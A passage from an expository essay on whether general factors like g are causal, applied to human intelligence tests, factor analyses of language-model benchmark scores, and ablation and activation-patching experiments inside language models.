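A numerical example makes the difference between the two operations clear. Suppose that people answer 31 items correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the test has a loading of 0.9 on g. If John is one standard deviation above the mean on g, his expected score is 31 + 0.9 × 10 = 40.

| | John's g | John's expected correct answers | Population mean | John's expected z-score |
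|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 40 | 31 | 0.9 |
| John lowered by one unit | 0 | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Everyone else raised by one unit | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Both operations reduce John's z-score to 0, but only lowering John changes how many items he gets right. Weinberger's reading covers both the z-score and the number correct, while Borsboom's purely between-person reading covers only the z-score. Borsboom replies that researchers can standardize these latent variable models without losing any empirical implication, which he takes as a sign that the models contain no testable hypotheses about individuals. His reply is reasonable for a single set of scores from one population, but less convincing when the population changes, because standardization then hides that John still answers 40 items correctly.

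Something like the last row of the table has happened in real populations. Borsboom and Haslbeck mention the Flynn effect, the long-term rise in IQ test performance across generations. Someone who performs exactly as they did decades ago will receive a lower IQ if the tester compares their performance with that of a more recent generation.

Borsboom argues that people make this sort of causal claim all the time. Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, and he would not have worn it if he had finished second. He could have finished second because he rode more slowly or because somebody else rode faster.

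The example works because the jersey depends on rank. If a rival had been faster, Nibali would have lost the jersey with the same time. Many consequences of test scores also depend on rank, such as places at a selective school or sales that go to whichever language model leads a ranking. An answer to a test item is more like Nibali's time, because other examinees' results don't change it. Borsboom himself says that psychologists don't have this relative sense of "cause" in mind when they describe g as a problem-solving module in the head, or extraversion as a cause of going to parties.

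### Why the others score higher

In the last row of the table, the population's mean rises from 31 to 40 correct answers. If this happens because somebody raised the other people's g, then g affects the scores of at least some of those people. The reply was meant to avoid this within-person effect, but here it occurs in the others instead of in John.

Borsboom also allows a change in the composition of the population, which avoids this problem. A researcher could replace low-scoring people with high-scoring ones until the mean of g reached 1, without changing anyone's intelligence. The mean test score would rise even if g caused nothing and only summarized how people's scores correlate. John's relative score would fall in either case, so this could not show whether g is a cause.

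Borsboom's reply therefore shows, as he intended, that a purely between-person reading can be consistent. But it either relies on effects within other people or describes a replacement whose result we could predict just as well from correlations.

Lowering John and raising everyone else may also be interventions on different variables. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, describe a similar difficulty with obesity. A diet, an exercise programme and the amputation of a leg all reduce body weight, but they affect lifespan differently. Some epidemiologists conclude that "the effect of body weight" is undefined until a researcher specifies how the weight would change. Pearl disagrees, arguing that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can specify an intervention, and that the side effects of actual interventions are a separate matter.

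John's z-score is the same whichever operation brings g to 0. But his number of correct answers is 31 or 40 depending on the operation, so do(g = 0) has no single effect on that number. The two operations can count as interventions on the same variable only if that variable is John's relative position and the outcome is also relative.

The same drop in John's θ can also have different effects on his chance of answering a single item correctly, depending on what caused the drop. Take an item with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5. At θ = 1, the item response formula gives John a probability of 0.68 of answering correctly, and lowering his ability to θ = 0 reduces this to 0.32. If everyone else improves by one unit instead and the researcher resets the population mean to 0, John's θ also becomes 0. But the item's difficulty is on the same scale, so it drops to −0.5, and John's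 probability remains 0.68.

The formula uses only the distance between John and the item, θ_i − b_j, which does not depend on other people's positions. John could keep his position relative to the items even if everyone else disappeared, although Borsboom is right that the zero point of θ is a convention. This objection requires the stochastic subject reading, on which the 0.68 is a property of John himself.

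### Adding ten stronger language models

Capability scores for language models have the same ambiguity whenever they are relative to the set of models tested. Suppose 40 models take a benchmark and average 50% correct, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Model A scores 60%, so its standardized score is (60 − 50)/10 = 1.00.

Now ten stronger language models come out, and each scores 80%. The calculation for all 50 is:

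- new mean: (40 × 50 + 10 × 80) / 50 = 56
- new variance: [40 × (10² + 6²) + 10 × 24²] / 50 = 224
- new standard deviation: √224 ≈ 15.0
- new standardized score of A: (60 − 56) / 15.0 ≈ 0.27

The 6 and the 24 are the distances of the old and new groups' means from 56. A's score has dropped from 1.00 to 0.27, although A has the same parameters and gives the same answers as before.

A developer could also lower A's standardized score to 0.27 in the original set by damaging A until it scored 52.7%. Both changes produce the same standardized score, but A's users would notice only the damage. A report that a language model's general capability "fell" would be ambiguous unless it included the comparison group or the raw score.

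The newcomers also increase the standard deviation. Language model B, which scored 40%, used to be 2.0 standard deviations below A and is now only 1.3 below, although neither model has changed. Adding weak language models would not simply reverse the effect. If the ten newcomers scored 20% instead of 80%, A would rise only to 1.07, because the mean would fall while the standard deviation grew.

The tester can avoid these changes by always using the original 40 language models as the reference group. A result of 60% will then always give a score of 1.00, whatever new models are released. The only way to set A's score to 0.27 is then to change how A performs on the benchmark. This makes the score a fact about A, though it doesn't show whether a general ability inside A produces it.

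### An unsatisfying reading

Borsboom ends his reply by saying that he doesn't find the purely between-person reading "desirable, plausible, or sensible". He finds it unsatisfying and thinks it can't support how psychologists use factors such as g and the Big Five. He writes that research on genes for intelligence, the effect of antidepressants on depression or the neural basis of personality hardly makes sense if it concerns only differences between people. He grants that there is much to be said for Weinberger's conclusion in practice, but denies that anyone who reads a latent variable model causally is logically committed to it.

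Borsboom and Haslbeck later moved closer to Weinberger and cited his article. They write that a theory of differences between people always needs some process within people to connect it to the data. For example, genetic differences can't lead to different IQ scores unless bodies produce proteins and grow brains. But the theory doesn't specify the process, which might involve brain volume, the brain's ability to rewire itself, or many small mechanisms.

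This view seems more plausible than either original position. On this view, something must happen inside individuals for a cause to make their scores differ, but it need not have the structure of the factor. For example, differences in training data could make language models' scores differ by giving some models memorized answers and others a better method of calculation. The cause would then act within every model it affected, but no single ability would have to act within all of them.

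### Associations within a person are not effects

The COGITO study followed people for a hundred days and measured which of their scores rose and fell together. That does not settle the question, because Weinberger's claim is about what would happen if someone's ability changed. Rohrer and Murayama argue that data on changes within people are neither necessary nor sufficient for establishing a causal effect, although they can help a great deal.

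Their example is whether being talkative makes people happier. For one person on one day, the effect is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the person's well-being that evening after a talkative day and Y(0) is their well-being after a quiet one. Nobody can observe both, since the person has only one version of that day. But suppose that researchers could make people talkative or quiet for a day and chose at random who would be which. As in a drug trial, the difference between the two groups' average well-being would then estimate the average effect:

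E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | talkative] − E[Y | quiet]

Each person takes part only once, so the researchers can learn about the average effect within people without following anyone over time.

Repeated measurements without random assignment can also mislead. A person may be more talkative and happier on days with a party, even if talking adds nothing to the enjoyment. Comparing today's talkativeness with tomorrow's happiness may not solve this, even after adjusting for today's happiness, because a party may make someone talkative at once but raise their happiness gradually over several days.

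Repeated measurements remove some alternative explanations. Differences in childhood or stable personality can make talkative people happier than quiet people, but if their influence stays constant, they can't explain why the same person is happier on some days than on others. Party attendance varies from day to day and could make a person both more talkative and happier, so researchers still have to measure it or assign talkativeness at random.

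A real effect can also fail to appear in such data if the cause hardly varies during the study or takes longer to work than the study lasts. COGITO found little sign of a general factor in how people's scores varied from day to day, which counts against a general ability that fluctuates daily. This result does not show that John's scores would stay the same if someone permanently raised his general ability.

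An effect within people also does not necessarily produce lasting differences between them. *Experiments in Daily Life* (Neubauer, Koval and colleagues, 2025) examines this for studies that randomly assign small interventions to the same people many times. For instance, coffee might make someone more alert than usual this morning, but people who drink it every day might adapt and end up no more alert than anyone else.

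Once a language model is trained and its parameters are fixed, its mathematics and coding scores could be uncorrelated over repeated runs even if raising some shared ability would improve both. During training, the two scores could rise together without any shared ability, because the training text contains both mathematics and code.

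## What benchmark correlations across language models show

Scores on different benchmarks nearly always correlate positively across language models. Researchers have found this in samples of a few dozen models and of several thousand, and most report one large factor. The factor is harder to interpret, because at least six different processes can produce the same correlations.

### From three factors to one

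Ryan Burnell and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models in 2023. According to Kearns, they used 29 language models from June 2021 to January 2023 and 34 tasks from HELM, Stanford University's collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They extracted three factors, which they called comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The fit was poor, as they expected with such a small sample. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, an early hint that the factors might track model size.

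In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger source, a public leaderboard on which Hugging Face tests downloadable language models under the same conditions. Removing redundant entries reduced the sample from 3,862 language models to 591. They expected the benchmarks to group as a leading theory of human abilities predicts, with separate factors for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge and so on, but no statistical model with that structure fitted the data acceptably. They found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Krakauer adds that they preferred to describe the general factor as achievement, which is closer to acquired knowledge than to intelligence.

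Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) mainly wanted to predict scores. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores with the most variance, then the next such sum, and so on. Unlike a factor model, this method has no residual term, so a benchmark's scoring errors become part of the estimated capability. Across 77 language models, three components accounted for 96.7% of the variance in seven benchmark scores, and the first alone accounted for about 80%. Ruan and colleagues then used the components to predict performance on more complex tasks.

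The 2026 analysis of 156 language models and ten benchmarks fits this trend towards a single factor. Haznitrama and colleagues chose the number of factors using parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those random scores would produce. Only one factor met this test, and it explained 75% of the variance. But how broad that factor is depends on which benchmarks are included. The same researchers gave ten language models Raven's matrices, a classic test of human reasoning made up of visual puzzles, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks.

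The percentages in these studies are not directly comparable. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.75, a one-factor model accounts for 75% of the variance however many benchmarks there are. The first principal component accounts for 77.5% with ten benchmarks and 80% with five, because it includes some of the residual variance.

The range of examinees matters even more. Krakauer notes that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test batteries. The higher figures for language models do not show that their intelligence is more general than people's, because the share also depends on how widely ability varies in the sample. If a test has a loading of 0.6, the factor accounts for 36% of its variance. Doubling the standard deviation of θ, with nothing else changed, raises that share to 4 × 0.36 / (4 × 0.36 + 0.64) = 69%. A sample that runs from obsolete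 language models to the best ones has a very wide spread, like a sample of people that includes both toddlers and professors.

### A large factor that fits badly

High loadings do not guarantee that one factor is enough. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) fitted a one-factor model to 3,792 language models and six benchmarks from the first version of the Hugging Face leaderboard. The loadings ranged from 0.65 for TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, to 0.997 for a set of school science questions.

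Yet the factor model fit very poorly on one standard index, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures how far the observed correlations lie from the ones the model implies, allowing for the model's complexity. The RMSEA was 0.304, and Federiakin counts values below 0.08 as acceptable. Benchmarks still correlated after the analysis had accounted for the factor, which violates the assumption of local independence. For example, general knowledge and school mathematics had a remaining correlation of 0.40, probably because the knowledge benchmark includes science and mathematics questions.

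The second version of the leaderboard, with 1,543 language models and six harder benchmarks, gave a better RMSEA of 0.134. Correcting the scores for lucky guesses reduced it to 0.092. To get an acceptable fit, Federiakin had to add links between five pairs of benchmarks with the raw scores and four pairs with the corrected ones, and only two pairs were the same. The general factor appeared in every version, but which benchmarks were correlated beyond it depended on how the leaderboard calculated its scores.

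### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer ran separate principal component analyses for language models from different periods to test whether the general factor changed as developers adopted new methods. The benchmarks included MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). A second set added GPQA Diamond (science).

| Period | Share of first component, four benchmarks | Share of first component, five benchmarks |
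|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 language models) | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8) | 92% (7) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7) | 77% (7) |
| September 2024 onwards | 64% (4) | – |

Krakauer's explanation is that all developers first took the same approach, training larger networks on more text, and then began to specialize. The last period includes language models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which helps more with competition mathematics than with recalling facts.

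The samples are too small to support much of this interpretation. Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the language models, which destroys any real correlation. With seven language models and four benchmarks, the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty. It would reach that level more often with only four language models. The 64% in the last row is therefore compatible with no general factor, and also with a strong one that happens to show up poorly in a sample of four language models. Krakauer calls the result for this period descriptive. The shuffling test did not confirm a second component in any period where it could be run.

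The fall from 92% to 77% has slightly better support, since both figures are well above chance. But each is based on seven language models, and the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores approach the maximum, the differences between language models shrink, which by itself lowers correlations. When Krakauer pooled all 22 language models with scores on the four benchmarks, the first component still explained 93% of the variance.

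Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets such negative correlations as trade-offs, for example between knowledge and programming, but most of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on the first component, so removing it makes each language model's five remainders add up to about zero. Five remainders with equal variances that add up to zero always have an average correlation of −1/4, almost the same as Krakauer's average.

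Competition mathematics still correlated with the science questions (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53). Arithmetic does not determine which pairs stay positive, so these could reflect two narrower abilities beneath the general factor, though the evidence comes from only 19 language models.

### Separating size from capability

Kearns used a much larger sample, 4,395 language models, again from the Hugging Face leaderboard. The scores came from 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice tasks such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. Scores on these subtasks correlated at 0.64 on average.

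Kearns suspected that a general factor in such data mostly reflects the number of parameters. Larger language models tend to score higher on nearly everything, and a statistical method for extracting the strongest common pattern will find this one even without data on model size. An ordinary five-factor analysis seemed to confirm the suspicion. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19. The language models' scores on this factor also rose with size, which predicted 47.4% of the variance in those scores (R² = 0.474).

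Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. In the notation used so far, with k for the capability and n_i for the number of parameters, it consists of two equations:

X_ij = Σ_k λ_jk θ_ik + e_ij

θ_ik = w_k log(n_i) + u_ik

The first equation is an ordinary factor model with several factors. The second divides each capability into a part that size predicts and a remainder u_ik. Two language models with 8 billion parameters have the same predicted part but can differ in the remainder. A model with 80 billion parameters has a predicted part w_k log(10) higher. The residual e_ij contains whatever is specific to a single subtask, such as a confusing answer format.

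Kearns also transformed the scores, because equal gains in percentage points do not reflect equal gains in capability. A score X becomes essentially log[(X − c) / (1 − X)], where c is the score expected from guessing (0.25 on questions with four options). An improvement from 60% to 67% then counts as 0.37 units, while an improvement from 90% to 97% counts as 1.31, because it removes most of the remaining errors.

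Kearns compared four versions, with and without size, on raw and transformed scores. Including size improved AIC and BIC, two indices that measure how probable a model makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. But it slightly worsened the match to the observed correlations, raising the RMSEA from 0.088 to 0.089 with raw scores and from 0.062 to 0.068 with transformed ones. The version with transformed scores and no size matched the correlations most closely.

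In the full structured model, the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first loaded most heavily on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on multi-step tasks. Kearns concludes that including size shows the general factor to be an illusion.

The results do not support that conclusion very well. The version with transformed scores but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation was enough to break up the dominant factor. The new factors were also no less related to size, since the second followed it more closely than the old dominant factor had (R² = 0.554). Kearns's model also allows the factors to correlate, so there could still be a more general factor above them.

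A factor that correlates with size could still be a real general capability. If size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, as in the structured model, larger networks would have more of a general capability, so it would correlate with size. Age similarly predicts children's vocabulary, but a vocabulary test measures more than age. Removing everything that size predicts may therefore remove part of the capability.

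Kearns then tested how well the capabilities predicted scores on new tasks. Kearns left out each of the 19 subtasks in turn and estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lower-scoring 80% of language models to learn how the capabilities related to scores on the left-out subtask, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model had a lower error than the principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask about sequences of events. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the structure, because the principal components came from raw scores and the structured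 capabilities from transformed ones. The much larger error for size alone is more informative, because capabilities that reflected only size could hardly have predicted the missing scores so much better than size did.

In the thesis, Kearns calls size an "upstream cause" of capabilities to motivate the model, but states that there is "no rigorous basis on which I can claim causality". All of the data are observations of finished language models, and Kearns suggests that future studies intervene on the networks.

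### Six processes behind the same correlations

The simplest explanation for the positive correlations is a common cause, an internal capacity that differs between language models and affects all their scores. The correlations could also arise without such a capacity.

Model size could make history and mathematics scores correlate even if they depend on separate mechanisms. A larger network might have room for more historical facts and, in other parts, for longer calculations. If size correlated at 0.7 with each score and nothing else linked them, the two scores would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

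In Kearns's results, model size explains only part of the correlation between subtasks. The subtask that size predicted best had an R² of 0.52, equivalent to a correlation with size of about 0.72. Size alone could therefore produce correlations between subtasks of up to roughly 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52, but the subtasks correlated at 0.64 on average and at up to 0.93. After Kearns subtracted what size predicted for each subtask, the average correlation was still 0.48. Some of this remainder may reflect other aspects of scale, because the number of parameters doesn't measure how long developers trained a model or how much text they used.

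Differences in training data could also produce positive correlations between benchmarks. A developer who collects more text and filters it better may end up with more good material on both history and mathematics. Leaked test questions could have a similar effect if some developers' text contained the answers to several benchmarks. Krakauer suggests that the correlations may arise because language models all learn from overlapping collections of internet text, but text that every model was trained on in the same way cannot explain why some models score higher than others.

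Newer language models also tend to do better on every benchmark. A later release date goes along with larger networks, better text and better training methods, but is not itself a cause. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line trend over time accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, with the lowest figure for school mathematics and the highest for the GPQA Diamond science questions. Removing this trend from all five benchmarks reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Language models that did better than the trend on one benchmark therefore still tended to do so on the others, although a straight line would miss any sudden jump in progress.

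Two theories from the study of human intelligence explain the correlations without assuming a general capacity. Krakauer notes that in both theories, g is a pattern in the scores and not a single thing in the mind.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed the older one in the 1910s. He supposed that the mind contains a great many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they happen to use some of the same bonds. Imagine 10,000 bonds that vary independently between language models. A mathematics benchmark uses 8,100 of them, a coding benchmark 6,400 and a general knowledge benchmark 3,600, all chosen at random. Each score is the sum of the bonds it uses, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

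- mathematics and coding: 5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 0.72
- mathematics and general knowledge: 2,916 / √(8,100 × 3,600) = 0.54
- coding and general knowledge: 2,304 / √(6,400 × 3,600) = 0.48

A single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gives exactly these correlations, because a test that uses a proportion p of all the bonds behaves as if it had a loading of √p on a general factor, even though the bonds are independent. David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn revived the theory in 2009 in a modern statistical form, and argued that we cannot use ordinary test scores to decide between it and Spearman's.

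In a language model, the bonds might be small operations such as copying a name from earlier in the text, keeping to an answer format or recalling a particular fact. Almost every benchmark requires reading instructions and choosing among options, so some overlap between benchmarks seems inevitable.

The second theory, mutualism, comes from Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006). They proposed that abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. With two abilities, growth in their model stops when

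x₁ = K₁ + c x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c x₁

where x is the final level of an ability, K is the level it would reach alone, and c is the amount of help it gets from the other one. Suppose that K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and equally variable across examinees. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is then 2c / (1 + c²). When c is 0.5, this comes to 0.8, although the two abilities have no common cause. For language models, the growth would take place during training.

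More benchmark scores of the same kind would not settle which explanation is right. The table lists evidence that could help.

| Process | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Common cause | Changing one internal capacity moves all scores, in proportion to their loadings |
| Scale | Correlations disappear among language models with equal size and training computation |
| Training data | Correlations disappear among language models trained on the same text |
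| Release date | Correlations disappear among language models from the same month |
| Overlapping processes | Disabling one process harms only the tasks that use it |
| Mutual reinforcement | Extra training in one ability speeds up later learning of another |

Several of these processes probably operate together. Researchers can study scale and data by training many language models and varying either scale or data while holding the other fixed. Runs that differ only in their seed provide a baseline. To separate a common cause from overlapping processes, researchers have to intervene inside a network, for example by testing whether an ablation harms several tasks. They have to follow scores through training to test for mutual reinforcement.

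### Language models as a sample

The usual statistics of factor analysis assume that the examinees are independent draws from a population, which released language models are not. Kearns points out that companies may publish only models that do well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than a human one. Krakauer adds that developers know the benchmarks and optimize for them.

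Selection of this kind can change the correlations. Suppose a company releases a language model only if its average score on mathematics and coding exceeds some threshold. A released model that is weak in mathematics must then be strong in coding. This makes the correlation between the two scores lower among released models than among all the models the company trained.

Many released language models are also closely related. The leaderboard that Kearns used had results for 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, or about 71 models per architecture. A rule of thumb in survey statistics is that n observations in clusters of size m provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent observations, where ρ is the correlation within a cluster. If ρ were 0.5, the 4,576 models would provide only about as much information as 126 independent ones. The value of ρ is unknown, and the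 rule strictly applies only to averages, but it shows why thousands of related models may provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

Shared mistakes provide more direct evidence of dependence, since good language models will often agree simply because they are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement only on questions that both models in a pair answered incorrectly. Among 349 language models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 language models on HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

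On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. A language model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Agreement also increased with accuracy, even between language models from different developers. The strongest language models, which often attract the most interest, may therefore be the least independent of each other.

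Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, however, because unrelated examinees tend to choose the same tempting wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore used the wrong answers of all the other models to estimate how often two language models should agree. To measure similarity without using the benchmarks, they collected the responses of 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and tested how well a file compression program could shorten two models' responses together. Responses that share patterns compress better together than separately. The researchers adjusted this measure for the length of the responses and the characters in them.

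Pairs of language models with less similar responses tended to share fewer wrong answers on each of the ten benchmarks, even after adjustment for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). Tieman and Markou also calculated a separate interval for each benchmark by resampling models instead of pairs, because each of the 38 models appears in 37 of the 703 pairs.

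Analyses that treat language models as independent tend to overstate how certain their results are. A factor as large as the one in the 156 language models probably still exists, but its exact share and the number of smaller factors are less certain. The 75% figure also describes those particular models, and would change if developers released different ones.

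## What an intervention inside one language model establishes

An experiment inside a single language model can rule out some of the explanations that benchmark correlations leave open. The experimenter changes one part of the model, leaves the rest alone and asks the same questions again. Two common methods are ablation and activation patching. Activation patching replaces the part's contribution with the one it makes on a different input.

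### Removing or replacing a part

For both methods, researchers first choose a part of the model, which can be a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block or a set of these. Patching also requires two inputs, a clean one and an altered one that looks much the same but has a different answer. For example, the clean input "Anna and Ben met before Anna gave the keys to" should continue with "Ben". If the altered input ends with "before Ben gave the keys to", the right answer is "Anna".

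The experimenter records the activation of the chosen part while the language model processes the altered sentence. The model then processes the clean sentence while the experimenter overwrites that part's activation with the recorded one. If "Anna" becomes more probable, the part carries some of the information about who receives the keys. In an ablation, the experimenter instead sets the activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and counts how many test answers are still correct. Removing almost anything from a network may do some harm, so a careful experimenter also repeats the ablation on randomly chosen parts of the same number and type.

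The effect of an intervention also depends on the replacement value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual choices on one scale, where +1 is a part's activation on the actual input, −1 is its activation on the altered input, and 0 is the midpoint. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on a false version of it, the midpoint is 3. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement is then a dose of −3, because zero is three times as far from the midpoint as 2 is. This gives the later layers a much stronger "false" signal than the false statement would, rather than silencing the neuron. In tests on four language models, later parts of the network responded roughly in proportion to the dose between +1 and −1, but not beyond.

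Networks can also compensate for a removed part, so an ablation can underestimate how much the part contributed. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this compensation to other parts that normally counteract the removed part's signal.

### What the necessity formula estimates

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, express the comparison with random parts as a formula. S is the set of parts under study, C is a random control set, and acc is the share of items that the language model answers correctly:

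necessity = [acc(do(C = 0)) − acc(do(S = 0))] / acc(intact)

If a language model gets 90% of the items right when intact, 30% with S zeroed, and 75% with the random control set C zeroed, the necessity of S is (0.75 − 0.30) / 0.90 = 0.5. Without the control, the relative drop would be (0.90 − 0.30) / 0.90 = 0.67, but zeroing C causes a drop a quarter as large.

Necessity in this sense is a narrow causal quantity. It is the average difference between removing S and removing the control parts in one network, over the items of one task (200 in the study), with zero as the replacement value. It doesn't compare removing S with leaving S in place. It can exceed 1 only if removing the control parts raises accuracy, and it was 1.03 for one task in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

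Removing parts of a language model can improve its performance considerably. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched three small language models for sets of up to three heads whose removal improved performance. In SmolLM3, zeroing one such set raised accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% on 1,000 arithmetic problems not used in the search. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 6 points.

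If a language model always picks the most probable token, it gives the same answer to an item every time. A researcher can therefore observe the effect of an ablation on a single answer by running the item once with the ablation and once without it. This is an advantage over experiments on people, in which individual effects are unobservable. The necessity formula averages over these effects, so it can hide items on which the ablation changed nothing or corrected a mistake.

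### Five heads for mathematics

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that matter most for mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming. They studied six language models with 512 to 1,920 heads each. Testing every head separately would have been slow, so they zeroed random groups of heads and used regression to estimate each head's effect.

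Suppose that a language model normally gets 78% of mathematics problems right. It gets 50% without heads 3, 17 and 40, 77% without heads 17 and 88, and 51% without heads 3 and 88. Head 3 is the obvious suspect, although nobody has tested it alone. The general form of this reasoning is

y_r = β₀ + Σ_h z_rh x_h + ε_r

where y_r is the accuracy in run r, β₀ is the accuracy with no heads removed, z_rh is 1 if run r zeroes head h and 0 otherwise, and x_h is the effect of zeroing that head. The error ε_r includes any interactions between heads. With 1,024 heads and only 100 runs, infinitely many sets of effects would fit the data equally well. Bair and colleagues therefore used the Lasso, a regression method that chooses the effects that minimize

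(1/2R) Σ_r (y_r − β₀ − Σ_h z_rh x_h)² + α Σ_h |x_h|

where R is the number of runs. The second term penalizes every effect that differs from zero, so the method tries to explain the results with few heads. It works only if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. The researchers then zeroed the five heads with the most negative estimates. The table shows the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The general score is the average of four benchmarks of knowledge, reading and everyday inference.

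| Language model | School mathematics | General score, without mathematics heads | Programming | General score, without programming heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −22.8 | −1.0 | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −40.8 | −1.3 | −10.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −40.6 | −1.0 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −31.7 | −0.7 | −49.0 | −1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −60.5 | −1.0 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −23.3 | −0.2 | −36.0 | −2.2 |

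In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing five random heads lowered the school mathematics score by only about 6 points. Zeroing the heads that the researchers had found with word problems also lowered the plain arithmetic score, by 60.2 points, and zeroing those they had found with plain arithmetic lowered the word problem score by 37.2 points. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages lowered the word problem score by 36.3 points, similar to the 40.6-point drop from zeroing them.

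Most of the damage in Llama 3.1 8B came from two heads, which alone accounted for a drop of 35 points. Earlier research had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This is a good reason to think the regression found something real.

The search is noisy, however. Each of the 100 runs for this model zeroed about 2% of the heads, so each head was zeroed in only about two runs. On average, the method found only one of the two heads that had the largest effects when the researchers tested every head separately. The five heads are also not enough on their own to do mathematics, because the language model performed poorly when the researchers kept the task's heads and removed most of the others. Bair and colleagues conclude that larger language models concentrate their capabilities more strongly in a few heads, but the largest Qwen model lost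 less performance in mathematics than either of the smaller ones.

### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

Li and Subramani's result was less clear-cut. They asked whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts matter across examples, and whether it is specific to that task. They tested five language models, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, sentences with two names like the one about the keys, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions.

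Patching every part separately would again have taken too long, so they estimated the effects. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the clean input and 1 on the altered one, and the right answer's log probability rises by 0.2 per unit of activation, patching should change it by about (1 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.4. One of their two methods, EAP-IG, averages this slope over several points between the two inputs. The other, RelP, uses different rules to trace the answer back through the network.

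For each of 1,000 examples, they took the 10% of parts with the highest scores as that example's circuit. A task's circuit contained the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. Llama 3.2 3B has 700 parts (heads and MLP blocks), so each example's circuit has 70. If an average of 62 of those are in the task's circuit, reuse is 89%.

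They measured specificity as the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is zeroed minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is zeroed. If addition loses 80 points without its own circuit and an average of 79 points without another task's, its specificity gap is 1 point.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
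| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific, while neuron circuits were specific but had few neurons that recurred from one example to the next. These conclusions also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

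The sentences with two names show how misleading a task's circuit can be about individual answers. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers also studied features, patterns that a separate network had learned to detect in the activations. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they zeroed the 256 features that recurred across these sentences, but zeroing each sentence's own most important features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences.

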